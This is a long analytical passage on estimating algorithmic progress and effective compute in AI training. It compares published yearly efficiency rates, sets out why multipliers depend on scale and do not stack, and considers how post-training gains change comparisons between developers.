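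The best-known number from Ho and colleagues, a gain of about 22,000x, is an extrapolation that assumes a doubling every 7.5 months from 2014 to 2023, or 14.4 doublings. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues give the period as 2012 to 2023, which would lower the yearly rate from 3x to 2.5x. They also argue from experiments that the total gain depends heavily on the scale of training and the choice of baseline. Ho and colleagues had warned that no comparison in their own data showed a gain of even 10,000x.

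#### Compute contributed more than algorithms

Over the same nine years, physical training compute grew about a million-fold by the paper's reckoning, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounts for 58 percent of that growth. (The paper's stated doubling time of six months would give a factor of only 260,000 in nine years, but this lowers compute's share only to 56 percent.)

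The researchers checked this with Shapley values, a game theory technique that divides credit among several causes by averaging what each adds over every possible order of introducing them. They attributed 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance to larger models and datasets, and 5 to 40 percent to algorithms. The algorithmic share depends on the starting point. Better use of data accounts for 24 percent of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network, an older design that reads text one word at a time, and GPT-3, but only 7 percent between a 2018 Transformer and GPT-3. The Transformer itself improved performance as much as about 9.6x more compute would have (90 percent interval 4.3x to 34.5x), which is nearly two years of average progress.

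#### Weaknesses in the data

Developers tended to introduce better methods and larger training runs at the same time, so the effects of the two are hard to separate in the fit. When the researchers dropped every Transformer from the data, the interval for the doubling time included negative numbers, so they couldn't rule out that methods had got worse.

The equation also assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods on a given date. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this assumption can bias the estimate of algorithmic progress. If the laboratories with the best methods also do the largest runs, the fit attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute, and the estimate is too low. If good methods let a laboratory use less compute, the estimate is too high. Whitfill's summary of the work, *Selection Bias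 in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, reports that the error reached a factor of four in either direction in a simulation. Experimental results gave weak evidence that the published rate was overstated by a factor of nine. Ho has since called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The 2024 study's data end in 2023 and cover only pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence for policymakers, still used the study's estimate of 3x a year to project a 27-fold improvement by the end of 2026. People closer to the work had begun to suggest higher numbers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes Amodei's 2025 guess that progress was about 4x a year, up from the 1.68x that his team had published in 2020.

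Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated overall progress in the two years to 2025 at 4.5x a year, and he was open to substantially higher figures. He reasoned that better data and reinforcement learning can make a model much more useful without improving its prediction of ordinary text, so an estimate based on loss misses part of the gain. He also suspected that progress in loss alone had fallen somewhat below 3x a year, because laboratories had turned their attention elsewhere. He arrived at 4.5x by eyeballing recent models rather than using a statistical method, and the figure would change with the mix of tasks.

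#### Estimates from a capability index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with a capability score. They used 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place all the models on one scale, an approach that Epoch AI also uses for its capability index. They then related each model's score to its training compute F:

capability = k × ln(F) + b

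The slope k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the model's algorithms and data. To estimate k separately from b, the researchers compared models of different sizes within the same family, which share a training recipe. They had enough data for only three families, all from Meta (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), with four models each. The average k was 0.168.

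Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. An older method would need ln(F) to increase by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, to produce the same improvement. Since e^1.77 is about 6, compute requirements fell about 6x a year. This estimate is very sensitive to k. Values of k from the LLaMA 2 models give 4x a year, those from the LLaMA 3.1 models give 20x, and the full range is 1x to 50x. Using the models with the best b at each date, instead of the most capable ones, raises the central estimate to 9x, with a range of 3x to 40x.

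These results also suggest that algorithms contributed a little over half of progress, compared with at most 40 percent in the 2024 study. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, and better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units of that with compute held constant. But the estimate for methods ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units, so their share could be anywhere from about a fifth to nine tenths.

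The statistical model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* gives a lower figure, 3x a year, with an interval of 2x to 40x.

#### Estimates of catch-up

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives a much higher estimate. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of score thresholds, Scher listed the models that reached the threshold with less compute than any earlier model had, and fitted a line to them. The slope of the line is the rate at which the compute needed to reach that score fell. For a score of 30, it fell by a factor of about 17 per year between December 2024 and September 2025.

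The median across the thresholds is 16x a year, and a weighted average is 57x, which Scher rounds to 60x. Results at individual thresholds vary widely, from 2x to 30,000x. The 30,000x comes from a trend line that starts with xAI's Grok 3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute. Methods are very unlikely to have improved tenfold in that week, so the gap shows that Grok 3 was an inefficient starting point.

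A direct comparison still suggests that fast catch-up is real. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the compute and did better on benchmarks. That is roughly 40x a year within one company. A commenter on Scher's post objected that newer models have had more training aimed at the benchmarks, and that some have probably seen the questions. Their forecasts were still fairly close. Scher expected the cost of matching a strong DeepSeek model to fall twentyfold in the year to September 2026, and the commenter expected it to fall about thirteenfold. Scher's overall estimate of catch-up progress is 20x a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 200x.

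#### A best guess, and a sceptic

In February 2026 Ho reviewed these estimates for Epoch AI and gave a best guess of 10x a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 50x. Ho called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and noted that 10x a year would mean a million-fold gain in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, two models with fairly similar designs. Comparing OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 on the MMLU exam suggests a smaller gain of 2x to 5x a year.

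*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a more sceptical estimate, that improvements to the core learning algorithm since the Transformer total no more than about 10x, or 30 percent a year. It tests this on nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600x less than the $43,000 or so that GPT-2 cost seven years earlier. The post attributes 6x of this to cheaper hardware, 5x to better algorithms, 2.5x to engineering that makes fuller use of the chips, and 8x to better data. Excluding hardware, the gain is 100x, or about 1.9x a year. The split is a guess by a writer who admits to having no experience of training language models, but it shows that a large fall in cost can be consistent with quite slow progress in the algorithms themselves.

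| Study | Data | What it measures | Yearly rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2012–2019 | Compute to match AlexNet on images | 1.7x | none |
| Epoch AI, computer vision | to 2022 | Image recognition, statistical fit | 2.5x | 1.4x–8x |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Pretraining loss | 3x | 1.5x–64x |
| Greenblatt | about 2023–2025 | Overall capability, by judgement | 4.5x | none |
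| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | to 2025 | Mostly pretraining, statistical fit | 3x | 2x–40x |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | to 2025 | Capability score, most capable models | 6x | 1x–50x |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | to 2025 | Capability score, most efficient models | 9x | 3x–40x |
| Scher | 2023–2025 | Least compute to reach a past score | 16x–60x | 2x–200x |
| Epoch AI, best guess | to early 2026 | All training, by judgement | 10x | 2x–50x |

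### Why the estimates differ

Scher's figures are higher than the others partly because matching an old result is easier than producing a new one. A follower can use the stronger model to generate training data, and it knows that the target is within reach. The rate for the best available models is harder to estimate because it depends on how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's best model. Nobody runs that experiment at full size, so researchers extrapolate from smaller runs. An efficiency multiplier measures this second rate, so 6x or 9x is a better starting point for calculating effective compute than 60x.

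Estimates also depend on whether progress is measured by loss or by benchmark scores. The 2024 study measures how well models predict Wikipedia and newspaper text, and a developer can make its models far better at programming without improving on that measure. Benchmark scores capture that gain, but they exaggerate progress if developers train for the benchmarks. Cotra and Denain found a sharp break in OpenAI's loss trend in early 2026, so a rate from 2023 may be a poor guide to the present even on the same measure.

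Better data probably explains much of what these studies call algorithmic progress. The 2024 study cannot separate cleaner data from better use of the same data. Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that the gains come mostly from data chosen to teach the skills that people now test. Millidge suggests that the older Llama 2 is probably better than Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody counts that as a capability worth having. Whether to count better data as algorithmic progress depends on the purpose. It makes sense to include it when comparing two developers, since a model trained on better data is a better model. But Greenblatt would keep data that a company buys from human workers separate from algorithms, because a rival with enough money can buy such data too, whereas a better algorithm may consist of a few ideas and a small amount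 of code.

Every study also depends on models whose training compute outsiders can estimate, which leaves out many of the best ones. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's score earlier and with less compute, but it is missing from Scher's data because there was no good estimate of its compute. Including it would have made that line less steep. The Rosetta Stone estimate takes its value of k from Meta's open models, but training recipes at the leading laboratories may scale differently.

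Some published figures measure the cost of running models, not of training them. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the price of a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13x a year since 2023. Gundlach and colleagues, in *The Price of Progress* (2025), find a similar trend, of which about 3x a year remains after they remove the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. This matches the 2024 estimate for pretraining only by coincidence. A company can distill an expensive model into a cheaper one, which lowers the price of using AI without reducing the compute needed to train the expensive model.

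### What an industry average says about two developers

An efficiency multiplier applies to a particular method and the developers who use it, but the yearly rates in the table describe the whole field. In the 2024 study, the multiplier depends only on the year, so two models from the same month have the same multiplier regardless of who trained them. Comparing two current models this way therefore always gives M_A / M_B = 1, and the effective-compute lead is the ratio of their training compute.

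The trend in the best models can differ from the progress of every individual developer. Suppose developer A's multiplier rises from 1 to 3 in a year while developer B's rises from 0.5 to 5, all against the same baseline. A has improved threefold and B tenfold, but the best multiplier in the industry has risen fivefold, from 1 to 5. That rate matches neither developer's progress, and it doesn't show that B has gone from half of A's efficiency to 1.7 times as much.

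A developer can measure its own progress more directly because it still has last year's methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes how a company would probably do it. In an invented example, a company trained its 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It uses the scaling curve for its 2025 methods to estimate how much compute they would need to match the 2026 model. If they would need 10^26 FLOP, the yearly gain is a little over 3x. Davidson guesses that rumours of 10x yearly gains inside the laboratories come from calculations of this kind.

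Even if two companies published these figures, dividing one by the other wouldn't give the lead, because each company measures improvement against its own previous methods. If A improved 10x in a year and B improved 3x, A gained a factor of 3.3 on B. But if B's methods were four times as efficient as A's at the start of the year, B is still ahead by 1.2x.

There is some evidence that developers progress at different speeds. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. The estimate varies from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks,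 and drops to 1.4x when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. These are rates of improvement in test results, not efficiency multipliers, so they can't be used directly in the formula for a lead. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

Outsiders can use the equation in the Rosetta Stone paper to roughly compare two developers' methods. Each model has its own b, and the ratio of two models' multipliers is exp((b_A − b_B)/k). A difference of 0.1 in b gives a ratio of 1.8x with the average k, 1.6x with the LLaMA 2 value and 2.3x with the LLaMA 3.1 value. Calculating b requires the model's training compute, though, which the leading companies rarely publish. The companies' capability scores are close. The ten best models in that study were within about 0.2 units of one another, or a little over four months of progress.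 In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on its capability index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, while Fable 5.1 led on software engineering, 167 to 164. The scores don't show whether a company owes its position to compute or to methods.

An industry average is more useful for estimating how long a compute advantage lasts. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's training compute and cannot get more. It can match the leader's current model once better methods have cut the compute requirement tenfold. That takes 25 months if the requirement falls 3x a year, 10 months at Scher's median of 16x a year, and less than 7 months at 60x a year. Scher's rates are relevant here because the follower is catching up with a known result, but they apply only if it can learn from the leader's published methods or its models' outputs.

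## Why can't efficiency gains simply be multiplied with compute?

Even if each developer had its own multiplier instead of an industry average, the formula E = C × M would still treat M as the same for training runs of any size. But some of the most important improvements in language models save little compute in a small run and a great deal in a large one.

### What a constant multiplier requires

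Suppose the baseline's loss above the floor is a·C^(−b), and a new method's is a'·C^(−b') with the same floor. Let M(C) be the multiplier at compute C, so that the new method needs only C / M(C) to match a baseline run of size C. Setting the two losses equal gives

M(C) = (a / a')^(1/b') × C^(1 − b/b')

If b and b' are equal, the exponent of C is zero and the multiplier is the same at every scale. The two curves are then parallel lines on a chart with logarithmic axes. If b' is larger than b, the new method's loss falls faster as compute grows, and the multiplier keeps rising. A developer quoting this scale-dependent gain has to state the size of run it applies to.

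### Experiments with old and new networks

Gundlach and colleagues tested which improvements have a constant multiplier. They first swapped one component at a time in a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, earlier saved the most compute, with a multiplier of 1.87x. Replacing SGD, an older rule for adjusting parameters, with AdamW gave 1.67x. A newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44x and a newer activation function 1.17x, while different learning rate schedules made less than 5 percent difference.

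These changes and the switch from an LSTM (the standard recurrent network before the Transformer) gave a combined efficiency gain of 7.9x. Published estimates for methods that were hard to test add factors of about 2x for mixture-of-experts designs, 3x for better data and 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying all of these gives about 76x, far below the 22,000x that the 2024 study estimated for 2012 to 2023.

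The researchers then looked for the missing gains at larger scale by training Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text. They tuned the learning rates for each family and fitted a scaling law to the best results. The exponent was 0.093 for a modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. These values make the power of C in the formula above 1 − 0.067/0.093 = 0.28, so each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the Transformer's multiplier.

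The measured gap between the two kinds of network was 7.9x at a loss of 5.3 and 29x at a loss of 4.4. Extending the curves for the same two kinds of network gives a gap of about 77x at the scale of 2017 training runs. For an early-style Transformer, the gap reaches 352x at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the researchers' figure for a typical notable model of 2023.

A Transformer with its post-2017 improvements removed had an exponent of 0.089, close enough to the 0.093 of the Transformer with them that the researchers treat the improvements as scale-independent. If the difference is real, though, the multiplier from the improvements grows as C^0.043, where C is compute, and nearly doubles when compute increases by six orders of magnitude.

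#### Dividing compute between model size and data

The gain from splitting compute better between model size and training data also depends on scale, but less regularly. A 2020 study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute for a larger model, while DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion.

Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the compute saved by switching to the later recipe. It gives a saving of 5.5x at 10^15 FLOP, almost nothing at 10^19, 3.7x at 1.3 × 10^22 and more than 40x at 10^25. A laboratory that compared the two recipes at 10^19 FLOP would have concluded that the choice didn't matter. The calculation assumes that developers followed the older recipe exactly, and for many models outsiders don't know which recipe the developer used.

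#### Accounting for the 22,000-fold gain

With both scale-dependent changes included, the researchers can explain a 3,360x gain by 2023. The Transformer contributes 352x, the rebalancing of size and data 3.7x, and everything else 2.6x. The first two account for 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. That leaves a gap of 6.5x to the full 22,000x, which could come from better data, tokenizers, or many small innovations that the experiments left out.

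The 3,360x total is a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer run took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP (at six FLOP per parameter per token), so the 2023 figure is nearly five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total would be 485x or 35,860x, even if both curves must pass through the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP. Researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. These uncertainties affect the size of the total much more than they affect the finding that most of it depends on scale.

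Much of what looks like steady invention could therefore be a few old ideas becoming more valuable as training runs grow. Epoch AI also considers this possible. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses figures from an earlier version of the paper, puts the gain from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400x when runs grow as they did, a doubling about every 7 months. When every run is held at 10^18 FLOP, the gain is only 155x, a doubling about every 13 months, and most of that comes from the one-time switch to the Transformer.

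### Gains that shrink or turn into losses

A multiplier can also fall as runs get larger. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* uses nanoGPT, an open-source reimplementation of GPT-2, to test whether a developer short of chips could still improve its models through better methods. The researchers called an improvement compute-independent if it helps at every scale and compute-dependent if it helps mainly in large runs. They trained each variant for 50,000 steps at two model sizes, about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and compared how many steps the variant and the baseline needed to reach the same loss.

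| Method | Researchers' classification | Multiplier, 50M model | Multiplier, 110M model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The three above combined | independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

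A value below 1 means that the method wasted compute. Both methods that hurt the small model change attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer relates each word to the others. Sparse attention relates each word to only some of the earlier words, and multi-query attention shares data between parts of the mechanism so that the finished model needs less memory to run. Both did almost no harm in the larger model, so a laboratory that tested them only at 50 million parameters might have rejected them too early.

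The paper's headline result, a combined gain of 3.5x, applies only to the smaller model. In a model about twice the size, the gain fell to 1.8x, which is unexpected for methods that are supposed to work equally well at every scale. One possible reason is the short training, since the full-size nanoGPT needs about 600,000 steps to converge. A short run would overstate the benefit of a method that speeds up only the early part of training.

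The result for sparse attention in the larger model is also doubtful, because the researchers report a lower loss than the baseline's, which by their definition should have given a multiplier above 1. They didn't test mixture of experts, and classified it as compute-dependent based on published results.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* concluded that developers had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest past algorithmic advances. A commenter on the forum version replied that the three largest advances on Epoch's list all began at tiny scale, and that the experiments don't show whether gains depend on compute.

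Tests at two small model sizes can't settle whether a method's efficiency multiplier grows with scale. But developers can discover a method in small runs and still find that its multiplier grows. In the smallest experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer already beat the LSTM by 7.9x, so its advantage was noticeable without a huge run, yet that advantage was many times larger at the scale of 2023.

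Some methods stop helping when compute is plentiful. Forethought cites a study in which discarding low-quality text improved small runs but hurt sufficiently large ones. In reinforcement learning, *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that which of two standard methods is more efficient depends on the compute budget. A developer therefore can't assume that a multiplier measured at one scale holds at another, where the gain may be larger or smaller.

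### How the baseline changes the size of a lead

When gains depend on scale, even a baseline that both developers share no longer cancels out of the lead.

Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with exponentially growing compute. The efficiency multiplier rises by 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM baseline, but stays at 2x against an ordinary Transformer, which implies no algorithmic progress. The models are the same in both comparisons, so the apparent progress comes entirely from the LSTM's poor use of extra compute. The second result depends on the assumption that mixture of experts gives a 2x gain at every scale, which may be wrong. Forethought cites two studies that put the gain at 7x for runs of 10^22 FLOP and 20x for runs of 10^20, and both found that it keeps increasing with compute.

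The choice of reference model also changes the size of a lead. Suppose two developers train the same modern Transformer, and A uses ten times as much compute as B. Measured against that Transformer, A's effective-compute lead is 10x. Measured against an LSTM, effective compute rises as C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39, so the lead is 10^1.39, or about 24x. Both figures follow from the definition and describe the same two training runs.

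A time lag is a more stable measure than a ratio, because converting the lead to months removes the discrepancy, provided the growth rate uses the same baseline as the lead. Suppose B's training compute grows 4.1x a year and its methods don't change. Against the Transformer baseline, B needs ln 10 / ln 4.1 years, or about 20 months, to reach A's present level. Against the LSTM baseline, B's effective compute grows 7.1x a year, so B needs ln 24 / ln 7.1 years, which is also about 20 months.

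Estimating a lead in months can go wrong when the lead and the growth rate use different baselines. Published growth rates often cover a decade or more, so they compare new methods with very old ones, while a comparison between two current developers would naturally use a recent baseline. Combining the 10x lead with the 7.1x growth rate gives 14 months instead of 20, so A would underestimate its lead by half a year.

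### One method, two developers

Davidson illustrates scale dependence with mixture of experts, a design in which the network contains many specialised sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token, while an ordinary, or dense, network uses every part for every token. In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, the method gives an efficiency gain of 1.1x over a dense network in a run of 10^20 FLOP and 4x in a run of 10^25.

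Suppose developer A trains at 10^25 FLOP, developer B trains at 10^20 FLOP, and both use mixture of experts. Against the dense baseline, A's efficiency multiplier is 4 and B's is 1.1, so the formula for a lead would give A a 3.6x algorithmic advantage even though both developers use the same algorithm.

Real competitors are closer together. If the multiplier grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, Davidson's numbers imply about 3.1x at 10^24 FLOP. Now let B train at 10^24 without mixture of experts while A trains at 10^25 with it. A's effective compute is 4 × 10^25 and B's is 10^24, a lead of 40x. It is tempting to say that 10x of this comes from compute and 4x from the algorithm, and there are two ways to check:

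- Give B as much compute as A. The lead falls from 40x to 4x, so compute was worth 10x and the method 4x.
- Give B the method instead. Its effective compute rises to 3.1 × 10^24 and the lead falls to 13x, so the method was worth 3.1x and compute 13x.

Both calculations are valid, and they differ because the method gives a larger gain to a developer with more compute. The Shapley values used in the 2024 study would average over the two orders and credit the method with about 3.5x. That is a consistent way to divide credit, but a developer would need one of the two separate figures. If A worries that the method will leak, it needs to know what B would gain at B's scale, which is 3.1x. If A wants to know what it would lose without the method, the answer is 4x.

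For a rival at 10^20 FLOP, a leaked method would add only 10 percent to effective compute. Gundlach and colleagues likewise conclude that developers with large budgets gain more from new algorithms than small ones do. But if a rival with little compute has already copied the method, getting more chips increases both the size of its runs and its efficiency multiplier. A leader that judged a leak by the rival's present compute would then underestimate the harm.

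### Does frequent remeasuring solve the problem?

Davidson argues that the distortion is small in practice. He is writing about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that automate AI research improve themselves faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips, rather than about competition between companies. If past algorithmic gains depended on growing training runs, that feedback would be weaker than past trends suggest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, attributes 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether such an explosion would occur to the rate of efficiency gains alone.

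Davidson's correction changes how a company measures its own progress. In his earlier example, a company gained a little over 3x in a year, but some of that gain came only because it tripled its compute between its 2025 and 2026 models. To remove that part, the company can train with its 2026 methods at the 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result, the gain at constant compute is 2.5x.

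Davidson thinks companies compare their methods with recent ones every few months, so the compute hardly grows between measurements and the bias stays small. His mixture-of-experts numbers support this, since tripling the compute raises the method's multiplier by 13 percent, while a thousandfold increase more than doubles it. His reply seems right for one company tracking its own recent rate of progress.

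Multiplying compute by efficiency gains doesn't work for comparing two companies, because each company measures its gains against its own recent baseline. Suppose company A adopted mixture of experts when its training runs used 10^22 FLOP, and recorded a gain of about 1.8x, the method's value at that scale. Every later baseline at A already included the method, so when A's runs grew to 10^25 FLOP, A recorded the method's extra benefit as a return on compute. Company B kept using dense networks until its own runs reached 10^25 FLOP, then switched and recorded a gain of 4x. If the companies' methods were otherwise the same throughout, they now train identical models with identical compute. Yet multiplying compute by each company's recorded gains puts B ahead by about 2.2x.

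A fixed old baseline exaggerates gains that depend on scale. Remeasuring often against a recent internal baseline avoids this, but the two companies' multipliers are then hard to compare because they no longer share a baseline. The companies would do better to agree on one recent method, such as the published recipe of an open model, and measure both companies' methods against it at the same amounts of compute. They would also have to report the multiplier at several run sizes, because a multiplier of 1.5x at A's scale could be 1.2x at B's.

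### Multipliers that do not stack

Even at a fixed scale, a developer can't find its total multiplier by multiplying the gains from its individual improvements. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer with a version in which they had undone four improvements. The product of the separate gains was 3.55x, but the measured gain was 1.33x. For the whole path from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the product was 21.7x and the measured gain was 7.9x. In both cases the product was about 2.7 times the measured gain.

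Putting a Model T engine into a modern car might make the car perform worse than the original Model T, because the other parts no longer fit the engine. Someone who tested each old part this way would conclude that every new part was very valuable, and would overestimate the total improvement by multiplying the results. Removing one component from a finely tuned network also creates a mismatch, so the measured loss in performance includes the effect of that mismatch.

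The size of the shortfall is uncertain. When the researchers compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves, the four improvements together gave 2.7x, much closer to the predicted 3.55x. In the nanoGPT tests, multiplying the three separate gains predicts 3.65x for the small model and 1.92x for the larger one, and the measured totals were 3.48x and 1.80x. The team that ran those tests thought the strong combined result suggested that the methods reinforced each other, but both totals are slightly below the simple products.

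An error of 2.7x is large compared with the leads between developers. In the earlier hypothetical case, A led B by 1.5x with a multiplier of 10. If A had calculated that 10 by multiplying separate test results, and the product was 2.7x too high, its real multiplier would be 3.7 and it would have only 0.56 times B's effective compute. A developer can avoid this error by testing its complete current method against a complete older one, which also costs less than testing every component separately.

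Interactions between improvements also matter when methods spread between developers. If an employee takes one of A's improvements to B, it may help less there because something in B's design already does the same job, or because it works well only with another component that B lacks. So A's test results are a poor guide to what B would gain.

### When the approach changes

A developer may invent a training approach so different that the old baseline cannot match its results. Gundlach and colleagues note that the efficiency multiplier may then be undefined, because a method whose performance has levelled off would need infinite compute to catch up.

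Effective compute becomes an unreliable measure well before a new approach beats the old one's lowest possible loss. On the invented loss curve used to introduce scaling laws, which has a floor of 2, reaching a loss of 2.10 takes 10 billion times the starting compute, and reaching 2.05 takes about 10 trillion times. If two developers use a new approach and reach 2.10 and 2.05, the leader has a thousandfold lead in effective compute because of a difference of 0.05 in loss. A third developer that reached 1.99 would have no defined effective compute, because no amount of compute gets the old approach below 2.

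The apparent size of a lead depends on whether it is measured against the old approach or the new one. Suppose that under a new approach, doubling the compute improves a model as much as a thousandfold increase used to. Two developers both use the approach, and A has twice as much compute as B. Measured against the new approach, A leads by 2x, and if B's compute triples every year, B will reach A's present level in under eight months. Measured against the old approach, A leads by 1,000x, which converts to two and a half years at an old growth rate of 16x a year.

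A single figure for effective compute also combines two kinds of improvement. In GovAI's model of automated research, greater efficiency lets AI systems do more of the work they can already do, greater capability lets them do new kinds of work, and neither can replace the other. One developer might be able to train last year's model with a hundredth of the compute, while another might have a model that can do things no earlier model could. Both could report the same multiplier, but they would have very different kinds of lead.

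If only the leader has the new approach, converting the lead into months no longer gives a useful number. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that a laboratory still using LSTMs would have needed 77 times as much compute as a Transformer laboratory in 2017, and hundreds of times as much by 2023. Even if its compute had quadrupled every year, it would have needed about three years to close the 2017 gap through bigger runs alone. But the Transformer's inventors had published their design, so a competitor could close most of the gap in the time it took to read the paper, write the code and train a new model.

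## How should gains from reinforcement learning and other post-training be counted?

Multipliers defined on pretraining don't capture gains from large-scale reinforcement learning, a recent change of approach. Most of the multipliers described so far measure how much compute a baseline would need to match a model's pretraining loss, and reinforcement learning begins only after pretraining. Two companies that reach the same loss therefore have the same effective compute under this formula, however different their finished models are.

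### Equal loss, unequal scores

In December 2026 Kaplan published the losses of Anthropic's models and their scores on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives the figures as 机器之心 reports them, next to the public scores and confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Sonnet 3.6 is the usual name for the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

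| Model | Release | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 (118–131) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 (140–144) |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131–139) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 (144–149) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 | 130 (fixed) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 (129–139) |
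| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 (138–143) |

The two companies measure loss on different texts, so only losses from the same company are comparable. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have practically the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, a larger gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. GPT-4.5, a larger model, has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A ranking by pretraining effective compute would put GPT-4.5 first.

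The two indices differ by at most 2.2 points for these models, and on Epoch AI's index the intervals for GPT-4.5 and o3 don't overlap. The step from Sonnet 3.5 to 3.6 is small enough to be noise, but the step to 3.7 isn't. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) points out that Anthropic tested its own models and OpenAI's in different configurations, which weakens comparisons between the companies but not the pattern within each one.

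Mowshowitz observes that the loss of OpenAI's models also hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that the company's progress in that time came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Those two models score 126 and 152 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI changed its tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort the first part of the loss comparison.

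Anthropic's 2026 models show the same pattern. According to 机器之心, Claude Fable 5.1 had a loss only 0.002 lower than Fable 5's but scored 4.7 points higher on the index. An unreleased model from August has almost the same loss as Fable 5.2 (0.238 against 0.237) but scores 3.6 points lower.

GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o with a pretraining loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, matching o3's 22-point gain over GPT-4o without reinforcement learning would have required a loss about 0.062 lower. OpenAI's loss was falling by only 0.022 a year before 2026, so this would have taken nearly three years, whereas o3 came out eleven months after GPT-4o. The estimate relies on a single pair of models, and the true figure is probably longer because GPT-4.5 probably also had better post-training than GPT-4o.

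Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, and says this roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and the shift to reinforcement learning. OpenAI released its first reasoning model five months later, so either the speedup is hard to date precisely or something else contributed.

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss sets a rough minimum for what a model can do, but no maximum. In a comparison of developers, pretraining effective compute therefore shows roughly the least that each company's models can do. How much more they can do depends on post-training, and this gain can be expressed in units of compute in several ways.

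### The compute-equivalent gain

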